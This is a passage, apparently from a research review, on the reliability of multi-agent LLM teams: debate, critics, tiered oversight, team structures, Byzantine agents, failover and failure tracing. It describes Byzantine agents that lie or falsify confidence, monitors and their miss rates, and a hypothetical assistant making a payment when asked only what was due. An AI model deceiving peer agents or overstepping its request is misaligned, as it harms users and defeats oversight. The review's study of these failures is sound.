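To build teams with more room to improve, Zhao and colleagues made many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. They then picked four whose answers complemented one another, rather than the four with the highest scores. Over five runs, these teams beat ordinary debating teams by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average.

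The researchers also tested the final step, a vote with a model judging ties, without the exchange. Accuracy was 76.5% when the vote used the agents' first answers and 78.5% when it used their answers after three rounds. The exchange therefore added about two points, although those rounds also used more computation.

Comparing debate with a vote among 20 answers comes closer to giving both methods an equal budget. Ordinary debate scored 3.2 points higher than the vote with Qwen3-4B and 1.9 points higher with OLMo-3-7B. For Qwen, 2.5 of the 3.2 points came from a single set of 60 moral questions, on which the vote scored 30% and debate scored 50%. This is weak evidence that debate works better than sampling more answers.

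More headroom did not guarantee a gain. On one set of mathematics problems, the four OLMo teams each had 3.3 to 6.3 points of headroom, but all finished with a lower score than their initial vote.

Debate also removes most of the disagreement that could warn of a wrong answer. Across Zhao and colleagues' tests, all four agents agreed on 66% of questions before debating and on 96% after five rounds, while the vote's accuracy rose only from 76% to 78%. By the end, the agents agreed on most of their wrong answers too. A company that asks the office manager to look at disputed invoices should therefore check for disagreement before the readers debate.

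### Confidence that tracks correctness

Agents can give more weight to answers that come with high confidence. Suppose that in the earlier example, right answers come with high confidence and add two counts, while wrong answers add one. Each reader's expected belief in £1,480 then rises from 60% to about 66% in one round. If the wrong answers come with high confidence instead, it falls to about 53%. Sharing confidence therefore helps only when confident answers are more often right, and language models often give wrong answers with high confidence.

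Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to attach a score from 0 to 10 to each answer and to use the other agents' scores. The training rewarded high scores on right answers and low scores on wrong ones. This training and varied starting answers together beat a plain vote by an average of about 2.4 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama across the same eight columns.

Some of that gain could come from training, since the plain vote used untrained models. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to pick the best answer from a group without rewarding them for accurate confidence. The versions with confidence beat these models by about 2.0 points with Qwen and 1.3 with Llama. Those margins are a better estimate of what the confidence scores contributed.

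Confidence can also determine whether agents debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a lead agent answers alone and software checks how much probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Another agent challenges the answer only if the model seems unsure, and the leader then revises it. If the leader is still unsure, a second agent can offer support.

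On 500 mathematics problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method scored 87.2%, compared with 86.4% for a vote among seven answers, 80.0% for a single answer and 74.8% for ordinary debate. Its main benefit was that it used fewer tokens, about 1,100 per problem compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for the debate. The gain over a single answer may not all come from the other agents, because none of the baselines gave an unsure leader a second try on its own.

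### Critics that can recognise a right answer

Zhao and colleagues tested directly whether models respond to the quality of an argument. They removed every stated answer from other agents' explanations and matched sound and flawed explanations for length. In all four combinations of model and question set, models favoured the right answer more after reading sound explanations than after reading flawed ones. This is evidence against the rule that models simply count answers.

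*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the counting model to include this kind of judgment. After reading the others' answers, an agent also adds counts from its own critique. Suppose an agent with five counts and a 60% belief in the right amount sees three answers, then adds one count from its critique. If the critique puts 80% of that count on the right amount, the agent's expected belief becomes (3 + 1.8 + 0.8)/9, or about 62%. If the critique puts only half of it there, the expected belief drops to about 59%. The critique therefore raises the expected belief only if it puts a larger share of its count on the right amount than the agent's existing belief does.

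The model also predicts that the benefit fades. As an agent accumulates counts, each new critique moves its belief less. Meanwhile, the agents become more alike, so the final vote corrects fewer errors. Liu and colleagues observed this on three of their four sets of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined.

Researchers trained models to judge between two conflicting solutions to the same problem, rewarding them for the right final answer. The comparison models were trained with conventional reinforcement learning on mathematics. The gain in the table is the average change in the accuracy of five agents' vote after one round of debate.

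| Model | Gain with conventional training | Gain with debate training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 points | 4.9 points |

Training clearly made the exchange more useful, but debate used ten calls while the vote used five. Voting outperformed debate when it used many more calls. The debate-trained Qwen3-8B averaged 61.6% after debating, while a vote among 32 of its separate answers (four on the easiest set) averaged 65.0%. These figures don't show which method would score higher with exactly ten calls.

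### Critics with a veto

An agent in a debate can ignore criticism, but some systems let critics block an answer. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for financial analysis in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*. Their company, Isotopes AI, runs it for customers.

A planner breaks the request into steps and sets criteria for an acceptable result. The user approves this plan before work begins. Executors then organise agents that write code and run it on the data, and critics check the results against the criteria. If a critic rejects something, the team tries again under the same plan, and after repeated rejections the system asks the user for help. The agents that write code and the critics use models from different companies so that they are less likely to make the same errors. Critics approve only the quality of the work, and permission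 to carry out the plan still comes from the user.

The researchers counted what happened in 522 customer sessions.

| Stage | Sessions reaching it | Sessions resolved there |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, with no rejection | 522 | 130 (24.9%) |
| Code critic | 392 | 337 (86.0%) |
| Chart critic | 392 | 7 (1.8%) |
| Critic of the finished output | 48 | 7 (14.6%) |

Users rejected the results of the remaining 41 sessions, or 7.9% of the total. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues conclude that the critics cut the error rate from 75% to 7.9%.

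Both figures are doubtful. The 75% includes every session in which a critic demanded changes, and the researchers acknowledge they could not measure how often critics rejected good work. The 7.9% covers only what users rejected. Users may accept a plausible but wrong total, so the true error rate could be higher.

Retries also add to the cost. In the 392 sessions that needed another attempt, 38.6% of the credits charged to customers went on attempts after the first. These attempts raised the cost by about 63% over that of the first attempts alone, not counting what the critics cost when they checked the first attempt. A difficult 28% of these sessions accounted for 68% of the retry credits.

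In one test, which closely resembles the invoice assistant's work, the system had to match nine PDF invoices from three suppliers against a list of recorded expenses. The code critic found that the extracted data lacked invoice numbers for one supplier, issue dates for another and totals for the third. The team rewrote the extraction code until the fields appeared, then matched eight invoices and correctly marked the ninth as awaiting payment.

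Over 20 runs of this task, the system got the right result 18 times. A single agent got it right in 6 of 10 runs and expressed high confidence every time. When the researchers asked the single agent to verify five correct answers, it changed three of them to wrong ones. These samples are too small to rule out chance, and they all come from one task.

Extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The system took about three times as long as the single agent, but a majority vote among three independent runs, each right 60% of the time, would be right only about 65% of the time.

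Running the code is a more likely explanation. The code critic's successes included syntax errors and misused programming interfaces, which often show up as soon as a program runs. Ordinary software could also detect an empty invoice-number field. The critic of the finished output resolved only 7 of the 48 sessions it reviewed, although these were probably harder because the earlier critics had not resolved them. The study did not test running the code without critics, so its results don't show how much the critics add.

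### Sending riskier cases to higher tiers

Having every critic review every answer takes a lot of computation. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that handles medical questions more like a hospital, where a specialist does not see every patient. The system recruits agents with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, and places them in up to three tiers. Each agent gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasons and a recommendation on whether to escalate the case. The case goes to the next tier if any agent recommends escalation or the tier agrees on it, unless the agents above send it back with feedback. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the answer.

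In this system, agents often asked for human review even when they were more than 90% confident, mostly because they had judged the risk to be high or critical.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tiered system scored highest on all five safety tests. The table gives percentage scores for four of them. The fifth used a different scale, on which the tiered system scored 4.85 and debate scored 4.81. The column for several roles is a useful comparison because it shows results for a single model that takes on the tiered roles.

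| Test | One call | One model, several roles | Vote | Debate | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Teaming | 48.5 | 57.9 | 54.4 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| SafetyBench | 90.8 | 87.0 | 85.2 | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Medical Triage | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 62.0 |
| MM-Safety | 84.7 | 89.2 | 78.6 | 87.4 | 90.3 |

On Red Teaming and MM-Safety, one model playing several roles achieved more than half of the tiered system's gain over a single call, so much of the benefit there may come from prompting the model to consider a case from several angles. On Medical Triage, which involves judging how urgently a patient needs care, the roles alone added about two points and the tiered system nearly nine. But a single model with explicit safety instructions scored 57.1 on that test, better than voting or debate. The comparison doesn't hold the number of model calls constant, so extra computation could explain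 part of the tiered system's remaining lead.

Information from outside the system had a larger effect. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

When the researchers removed one tier at a time, removing the lowest hurt results the most. Putting more advanced models in the lower tiers also improved results by over 2% compared with less favourable arrangements. This makes sense because the lower tiers usually decide which cases the higher ones see. If the first tier fails to flag a fifth of the risky cases, the specialists above it will never see those cases, however accurate they are.

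## How the structure of a team spreads or contains errors

In any team, including the tiered medical system, the connections between agents determine which agents can notice a mistake and how many others will act on it.

### Four ways to arrange a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The researchers, from Google and MIT, extended the study in 2026. To picture the teams, suppose the invoice company wants a report at the end of each month on what it owes its suppliers.

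With independent workers, three agents each work on the report without contact, and a final step joins their results. In this study, that step involved no vote or comparison, so it could not remove a mistake.

In a centralized team, an orchestrator agent divides the work among three sub-agents, reads their results and can ask for another round. The sub-agents do not communicate with one another.

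In a team of peers, no agent is in charge. Three agents debate for three rounds, as in the last section, but they also make tool calls.

A mixture has an orchestrator but also lets the sub-agents send some messages directly to one another.

### When a team beats a single agent

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of structure, model and task set, using six task sets and nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every structure had the same tools and prompts, and a matched budget that averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. The agents in a team shared the budget that a single agent had to itself, so extra computation can't explain a team's gains, although it might in many studies of debate.

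The table shows the percentage change in success rate relative to a single agent's. For example, an 80.8% gain on financial analysis means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent workers | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
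| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

Peers did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%), but did 41.5% worse on planning. The average change across all the teams and tasks was −0.3%. The figures for software repair and command-line work are the least certain, because each combination of model and structure attempted only 20 of those tasks.

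Much of the difference seems to come from whether a task divides into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations. The planning tasks involve making items in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. When an orchestrator split the recipe, the inventory check and the crafting among three agents, the team spent much of its budget sharing information that a single agent could see at once.

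Teams also took more turns than a single agent, which averaged 7.2 per task. Independent workers averaged 11.4 (58% more), peers 26.1 (263% more), teams with an orchestrator 27.7 (285% more) and the mixture 44.3 (515% more). Kim and colleagues describe these percentages as an overhead of messages between agents, but they match the increases in turns, and the independent workers sent one another no messages. With a fixed budget, agents that take more turns can reason less in each one. The mixture also had the highest rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for teams with an orchestrator alone.

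Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, because a good agent leaves fewer mistakes to fix, but a team still has to coordinate. There are exceptions in both directions. A team of peers outperformed a single agent that already completed 62.9% of office tasks, while a team with an orchestrator did worse than a single agent that completed only 34.4% of command-line tasks.

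The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker than the paper suggests. The 260 combinations come from only six sets of tasks, and results within a set tend to be similar. When the researchers allowed for this, the evidence that a higher single-agent score reduces the benefit of more agents was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The significant result they cite (p = 0.004) shows only that success rates are higher overall on tasks where a single agent does well. The 45% figure is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb.

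Tests of three newer models on web research fit the general pattern. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45% of tasks alone and 48% with its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%. However, the researchers' formula predicted that the mixture would be the best structure for all three models, and it was best for none of them. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so if the threshold holds, a single agent now exceeds it on many more tasks.

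### What the factor of 17 measures

The study's most repeated figures are its "error amplification" factors, which are 17.2 for independent workers, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the mixture and 4.4 for a central orchestrator. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so no team could fail even twice as often, and the factor of 17.2 cannot mean that independent workers failed on 17 times as many tasks.

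The factors are estimates, based on the text in the agents' traces, of how much extra work results from failures of coordination. Kim and colleagues define a separate measure for failed tasks, which is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. They put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report imply even smaller differences:

| Structure | Average failure rate | Compared with a single agent |
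|---|---|---|
| Independent workers | 63.0% | 1.18 times |
| Mixture | 54.8% | 1.03 times |
| Central orchestrator | 53.7% | 1.01 times |
| Peers | 52.3% | 0.98 times |

The factor of 17.2 is hard to interpret even as an estimate of extra work. The independent workers did not coordinate and had no recorded coordination failures, yet their factor is the highest. The researchers also used one constant for each structure across all six sets of tasks. In their statistical analysis, the factor had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.658).

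The paper's introduction encourages the misreading by describing the 17.2 as the result of individual mistakes that cascade to the final output. Later papers have repeated this description. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) write that uncoordinated systems can amplify errors by up to 17 times. They credit this to Cemri and colleagues, whose study sorted multi-agent system failures into 14 types.

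*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the factors alongside a theorem about failure probabilities. The theorem shows why the factors can't be ratios of error rates. Suppose n agents each do a separate part of a job, each is independently wrong with probability p, and one wrong part spoils the result. The job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np, so three agents can fail at most three times as often as one agent doing one part. If each of three workers has a 10% chance of getting its share of the suppliers wrong, the company's report is wrong 27.1% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as one worker's share.

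If an orchestrator caught 60% of the workers' errors, each worker's chance of passing on a mistake would fall to 4%, and the report would be wrong 11.5% of the time. In practice, checking seems to have caught far fewer errors. Kim and colleagues report that factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% in teams where an orchestrator or peers checked the work, and rose by 4.6% among independent workers. Checking helped most when an agent had left out something already established. The rate of these omissions was 24.1% with independent workers and 8.3% with an orchestrator.

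### How information gets lost and errors spread

An orchestrator can also lose correct information. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which one agent passes on the name of a verified software image and another, working from different information, names a different image. A third agent combines their work into a complete and valid deployment file that leaves out the verified image.

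The researchers measured this kind of loss by planting unique identifiers in messages and recording how far each one travelled through the team. The team's structure explained between 7% and 40% of the variation in that distance, comparable to the effect of choosing a different model. Simple chains preserved identifiers better than teams in which one agent had to merge several inputs. The merging agent tended to drop a requirement that only one of its sources mentioned. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, because each was written for a particular structure, although the researchers compared tasks of similar type and complexity.

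Suppose two of the invoice company's sub-agents report that a bill is due and a third reports that half the goods arrived broken. An orchestrator that summarises the majority view will leave out the damage, even though it should stop the payment.

False information can spread through the same connections. When Mazumder and colleagues gave one agent a false statement, it influenced 17.7% of other agents' later responses with GPT 4.1 mini and 40.3% with Llama 3.1 8B. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this spread as a contagion. An agent is more likely to adopt an error it hears from several others, even if they all got it from one source. The error therefore spreads fastest when agents have many connections and rarely correct what they receive.

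The effect of an error also depends on where it enters. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) tested six multi-agent workflows with three models on questions that require combining facts. In every combination, accuracy was lower when an error was in the agents' shared task description than when it reached only one agent. If the month-end request names the wrong month, every sub-agent will add up the wrong bills and their results will agree.

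### Teams with a faulty member

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of how well different team structures withstand a faulty agent. The test covered six existing systems, two for each of three structures. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, agents talk to one another as equals. In a hierarchical team, a higher-level agent oversees others, which can also talk among themselves.

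The researchers made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by intercepting its messages and putting errors into a fifth of the lines. The other agents did not know it was faulty. The teams used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o to write code, solve arithmetic puzzles, translate sentences and judge the quality of text.

Average performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear teams. The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The size of the drop is less certain, because the paper's conclusion reports larger drops for hierarchical teams: 12.1% for one kind of fault and 9.2% for the other.

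Huang and colleagues suggest that the higher-level agent could recover from errors because it saw several versions of the same answer, so the hierarchy itself may not be what helped. In one hierarchical system, for example, a judge heard two debaters, only one of which was faulty. In the linear teams, the faulty agent was the only one writing code.

Faults did more damage in the agents that gave instructions than in the agents that carried them out. In a flat team of two, accuracy on coding problems was 29.3% when the agent doing the work was faulty and 25.3% when the agent instructing it was. In a linear team, accuracy was 26.8% with a faulty programmer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. Each difference amounts to only seven or eight of the 164 problems. Neither team was hierarchical, so the 5.5% figure does not show how well a hierarchy tolerates a fault in its top agent.

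Later work found the opposite ranking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study with 29,000 runs that introduced faults into the messages between agents. Flat teams completed 53% of their tasks, while linear and hierarchical teams completed about 3%. Flat teams did better because information could reach its destination by another path. In 21% of the failures, there was no immediate sign of a problem.

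The two results are compatible if containing errors depends on having a second source for each piece of information. Huang's hierarchical teams had several agents working on the same problem. In a hierarchy where each sub-agent has a different job and reports only to the orchestrator, one corrupted message can remove the only copy of a fact. The invoice assistant has this weakness because its finance sub-agent receives only what the orchestrator passes on.

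Adding checks helped Huang's weaker teams considerably. The researchers told each agent to challenge the work it received, and added an inspector that read and corrected every message. In one linear team, a faulty programmer had cut accuracy on code from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two checks together raised it to 75.0%. All six of the original teams accepted a piece of broken code once it had a comment beside it marking the bug as fixed.

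### How many bad members a group can tolerate

The faulty agents in these tests made mistakes, but they did not try to turn the others against one another. A Byzantine agent can do anything, including telling different agents different things. A group can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its agents are Byzantine. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives this classical result as N ≥ 3B + 1, where N is the total number of agents and B is the number of Byzantine ones. Tolerating two Byzantine agents therefore takes a group of at least seven, and tolerating three takes at least ten.

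Three agents are too few to tolerate even one. Suppose agent A tells agent B that a bill is for £1,480, and agent C tells B that A gave it a figure of £14,800. Either A told them different things or C is lying about what A said, and B has no way to tell which. A fourth agent could report what A told it and settle the matter. (The bound assumes that agents can't prove what they received from others, for example with digital signatures.)

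The bound gives the conditions under which some procedure can guarantee agreement, but language models asked to agree may not find that procedure. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents on a very simple task. The agents started with numbers between 0 and 50 and had to settle on any one of those starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another.

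Only 41.6% of 600 runs with no malicious agents ended in a valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Agreement was less common in larger groups and when Qwen3-14B's prompt included a warning that malicious agents might be present, even though none were. Adding malicious agents reduced agreement further, mostly because groups ran out of time; they rarely settled on an invalid number. In a payment system, running out of time is safer than agreeing on an invalid number, provided the software holds the payment when time runs out.

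Anand and Pappas found that a few lines of ordinary software could largely solve this problem. In each round, the software removed the B highest and B lowest proposals, where B is the number of agents that may be bad, and showed the rest to the agents. If five agents propose 2, 20, 21, 23 and 49 and one of them may be bad, each honest agent sees only 20, 21 and 23. In one set of ten trials with 15 honest agents and two bad ones, the filter raised agreement from 10% to 100%. The agents were small Llama models. The filter suits numbers, which software can sort, better than plans or written answers.

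The filter also kept working when the number of bad agents exceeded the classical limit. This is consistent with the bound, which means only that some attacker could then defeat any procedure. The bad agents in this test pushed towards 0 or 50 and had no information about the filter, so it removed exactly the values they proposed. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer attacker could propose values within the range of the honest agents' values.

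### Six bad members in seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven language-model agents, six of them "malicious", answered seven to nine of ten arithmetic questions correctly, depending on how the agents were connected. The classical bound allows only two such members in a group of seven.

The six "malicious" agents, though, were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, with an ordinary prompt asking them to be helpful and solve the problem, so they were not trying to do harm. The one good agent was GPT-4o-mini. The researchers chose ten questions on which weaker models tended to do worse, but between 63% and 71% of the agents' answers were correct before they exchanged any messages. If the six had always been wrong, at most one in seven answers, or about 14%, could have been correct. The test therefore shows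 that a group can do well when most of its members are fairly good at arithmetic.

In another of their experiments, which comes closer to the claim, only one agent in seven started with the right answer, yet the group answered all ten questions correctly. A classifier that the researchers had trained on answers marked right or wrong estimated each agent's confidence from the model's internal activity. Agents adopted answers from more confident neighbours, and the group chose the answer with the highest average confidence. This works only if the confidence scores are trustworthy. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that a truly Byzantine agent could falsify its confidence, and proposes that the agents receiving a message judge its reliability themselves.

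The classical problem assumes that an honest agent can rely only on what the others tell it, so it does not cover agents that can check an answer themselves. An agent that can add up an invoice does not need to trust anyone else's total, and has no good reason to change its own because six other agents report false ones. If all the honest agents can do the sum reliably, they will agree without exchanging any messages, however many bad agents there are. The group's final answer will still be wrong if it is decided by majority vote and most of the voters are bad, so whatever combines the answers must also check the sum.

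This exception covers only arithmetic and code that an agent can run against good tests. A group of language models is still subject to the bound for facts that an agent can learn only from others, such as what the manager said or whether the goods arrived. Berdoz and colleagues' results suggest that the group may do much worse than the bound allows.

### Replacing an agent that fails

Checks on an agent's work are little help if the agent stops responding. Conventional systems handle this with failover, in which a replacement takes over a failed component's job. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) applies failover to teams of agents.

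In one system, every message to or from an agent passes through a software proxy. The proxy sets a time limit for the agent's reply. It also has a language model assess the work of other agents against criteria for their roles, and sends unsatisfactory work back with feedback. If an agent misses the time limit or fails too many of these assessments, a separate "meta-agent" replaces it with a new agent that has revised instructions, while the rest of the team continues as before.

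Lee and colleagues tested this by shutting down agents at random, scrambling their prompts and corrupting their outputs. They compared it with Huang and colleagues' challenger and inspector, using GPT-4.1 mini for both. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nothing went wrong and when agents were shut down.

| Tasks | MA-Mesh, no faults | MA-Mesh, agents shut down | Challenger and inspector, no faults | Challenger and inspector, agents shut down |
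|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a graphical interface | 75.3 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 4.5 |
| Web applications | 59.7 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 5.7 |
| Tool use | 32.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 14.8 |
| Science questions | 67.7 | 61.9 | 65.2 | 35.4 |

MA-Mesh lost 3 to 6 points when agents were shut down. The challenger and inspector lost far more because they can correct a bad message but can't replace an agent that has stopped. MA-Mesh lost 6 to 10 points when all three kinds of fault occurred at once.

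MA-Mesh relied on both assessment and replacement. On web applications with all three kinds of fault, it completed 49.8% of tasks, but only 17.6% without the assessments and 4.1% without replacement. The proxies and replacements made up about a third of MA-Mesh's running cost, although its total cost was slightly below that of the two comparison systems.

The proxies identified every agent that had been shut down, which is easy to do with a time limit. They also identified between 75% and 98% of agents with corrupted outputs. These figures resemble a miss rate, but the researchers do not report the equivalent of a false-block rate, which is how often the proxies replaced an agent that was working properly.

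Replacing an agent is riskier when agents act on the outside world. Suppose the finance sub-agent sends a payment and then stops before reporting it. Its replacement may see an unfinished job and pay the supplier again. To prevent this, the invoice company would need the bank to reject a second payment with the same reference, or the replacement to check the account before trying again. The tasks in these tests were mostly writing programs and answering questions, where a repeated attempt does no harm.

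### When the orchestrator fails

Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the meta-agent never fail, and leave the underlying infrastructure to handle any such failures. Any system of this kind needs some part that decides when to replace the others. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) puts this job in a separate control layer, which monitors the agents, diagnoses faults and attempts repairs within a fixed budget. The layer saves the state of the work so that a repair need not start from the beginning, but the layer itself also has to keep running.

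If an orchestrator crashes, ordinary software can detect this, start another copy and give it the saved record of the work. An orchestrator that keeps running with a bad plan is harder to handle, because the agents below it may carry out the plan perfectly. *OrchestraBench* (2026) notes that when an orchestrator sends a task to the wrong agent, the result can still look plausible, so nobody notices the mistake.

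Bad plans appear to be a common cause of failure. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) analysed failures in research, coding, web browsing and document search, and identified the orchestrator as the main bottleneck. The Australian AI Safety Institute cites Barrak's study of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

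The orchestrator does not necessarily need the strongest model. Kim and colleagues tested teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company on web research. For all three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents scored 2 to 5 points higher than the reverse. Those gaps are small for a test with 100 tasks, and a weak orchestrator may still produce a sound plan when the task is easy to divide.

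A critic that sees only the plan and the results can't tell whether the plan matches the request. For example, the manager asked the invoice assistant only what was due, but the assistant made a payment. That payment would pass every check against the assistant's own plan. To catch the mistake, a checker needs to get the manager's original words from somewhere other than the orchestrator.

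## Recording and tracing failures across agents

The trace is one place to find the manager's original words, as long as software stored them when the manager typed them and the orchestrator cannot edit them. Engineers call a system with good traces observable, but they use the word for three different abilities: recording what happened, detecting that something went wrong, and identifying the agent and step responsible. A company with a complete record may still be unable to detect a failure or identify its source.

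Recording is useful even on its own. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Research system, in which a lead agent sends sub-agents to search in parallel. Users complained that the system missed information that was easy to find. Anthropic's team could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools until it added tracing to the live system.

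### A misreading that surfaces at payment

Suppose the manager asks the invoice assistant to pay this week's bills, and the company has £9,000 in the bank. The assistant again misreads £1,480 as £14,800. A shortened trace might look like this:

| Step | Who acts | What the trace records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office manager | Asks the assistant to pay this week's bills |
| 2 | Assistant | Opens a supplier's email and the scanned invoice |
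| 3 | Assistant | Notes an amount due of £14,800 |
| 4 | Assistant | Sends the finance sub-agent the supplier's name, account number and amount |
| 5 | Finance sub-agent | Asks the bank to pay £14,800 |
| 6 | Bank | Refuses because the account holds only £9,000 |

The first visible sign of trouble is the refusal at step 6, which makes the finance sub-agent look responsible. Someone who reads only the last error might move more money into the account and try again. If the account had held £20,000, the bank would have paid and the trace would contain no error message.

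The mistake to fix is at step 3. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. Changing the amount at step 4 or 5 would also fix the payment, but step 3 comes first.

Finding the decisive error here requires the scan. If the trace stores only what the agents wrote, steps 3 to 5 agree with one another and nothing looks wrong.

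### What usually goes wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses traces from seven multi-agent systems to develop MAST, a classification of 14 failure types in three groups. System design issues include ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps and losing the conversation history. Misalignment between agents includes withholding information and ignoring what another agent contributed. The verification group covers teams that stop too early or do not check their results properly.

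Cemri and colleagues developed the failure types from 150 traces with the help of expert annotators. The annotators' labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers used OpenAI's o1 model, whose labels matched the humans' with a kappa of 0.77, to label 1,642 traces.

Verification problems accounted for 23.5% of the failures, or 21.3% in a smaller set of 210 traces. Of the 23.5%, 6.2 points came from teams that stopped too early and about 17 from missing or faulty checks. Calculating how often checks miss errors would require knowing how many errors each check had a chance to catch. The traces come from older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and from teams that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes further failures that arise only when agents hold private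 information or act for different principals.

The share also depends on how researchers assign blame. If a critic had approved the £14,800 before step 5, the decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition would still be the assistant's, because it came first. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blame a checker that misses an error it was supposed to catch, because the team could have recovered until then. Their rule would count more failures as verification failures.

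### Naming the agent and the step

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 traces of failed runs from 127 systems. One system was Magentic-One, a Microsoft team of five agents that can browse the web and work with files, and an algorithm generated the others. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours finding the decisive errors, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

The researchers then gave the same job to GPT-4o. When it read a whole trace at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. It found the exact step most often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but even then it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for picking a step at random. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent may act many times in a trace, so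 a guess can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Longer traces were harder. On Magentic-One traces of 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o almost never found the right step.

Part of the problem was that these traces recorded what agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. They collected 220 new failures and included the agents' inputs and settings. With outputs alone, a model named the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. With the full record, it named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. When the model could also rerun the system from a suspect step to test whether a correction helped, it named the right step 33% of the time.

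In these tests, the model also had the correct answer to the original task, which a company investigating a failure may not have. Without that answer, the best method found the right step 28% of the time. In Magentic-One's traces, most decisive errors came early, but the model located only 8% of those in the first third of the run, compared with 52% of those in the last third.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried giving the model better evidence in *AgentRx*. Their system writes rules for a run based on the tools' specifications, any company policy and what has happened so far. It then checks each step against those rules. For example, when a shop's agent told a customer that 11 types of T-shirt were available, the system checked the number by counting the types in the shop's data. A model then reads the list of broken rules and a checklist of failure types, and picks the first error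 from which the run did not recover.

The table shows how often GPT-5 found the exact step with and without this help.

| Tasks | Median steps per run | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with rules and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Magentic-One's web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Retail customer service (one agent) | 36 | 29.9% | 39.3% |

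The paper's headline results are slightly higher, at 36.4% to 82.5%, because they use the best-performing version for each set of tasks. The 82.5% comes from a version that used the checklist without the rules, on runs with a median of only three steps.

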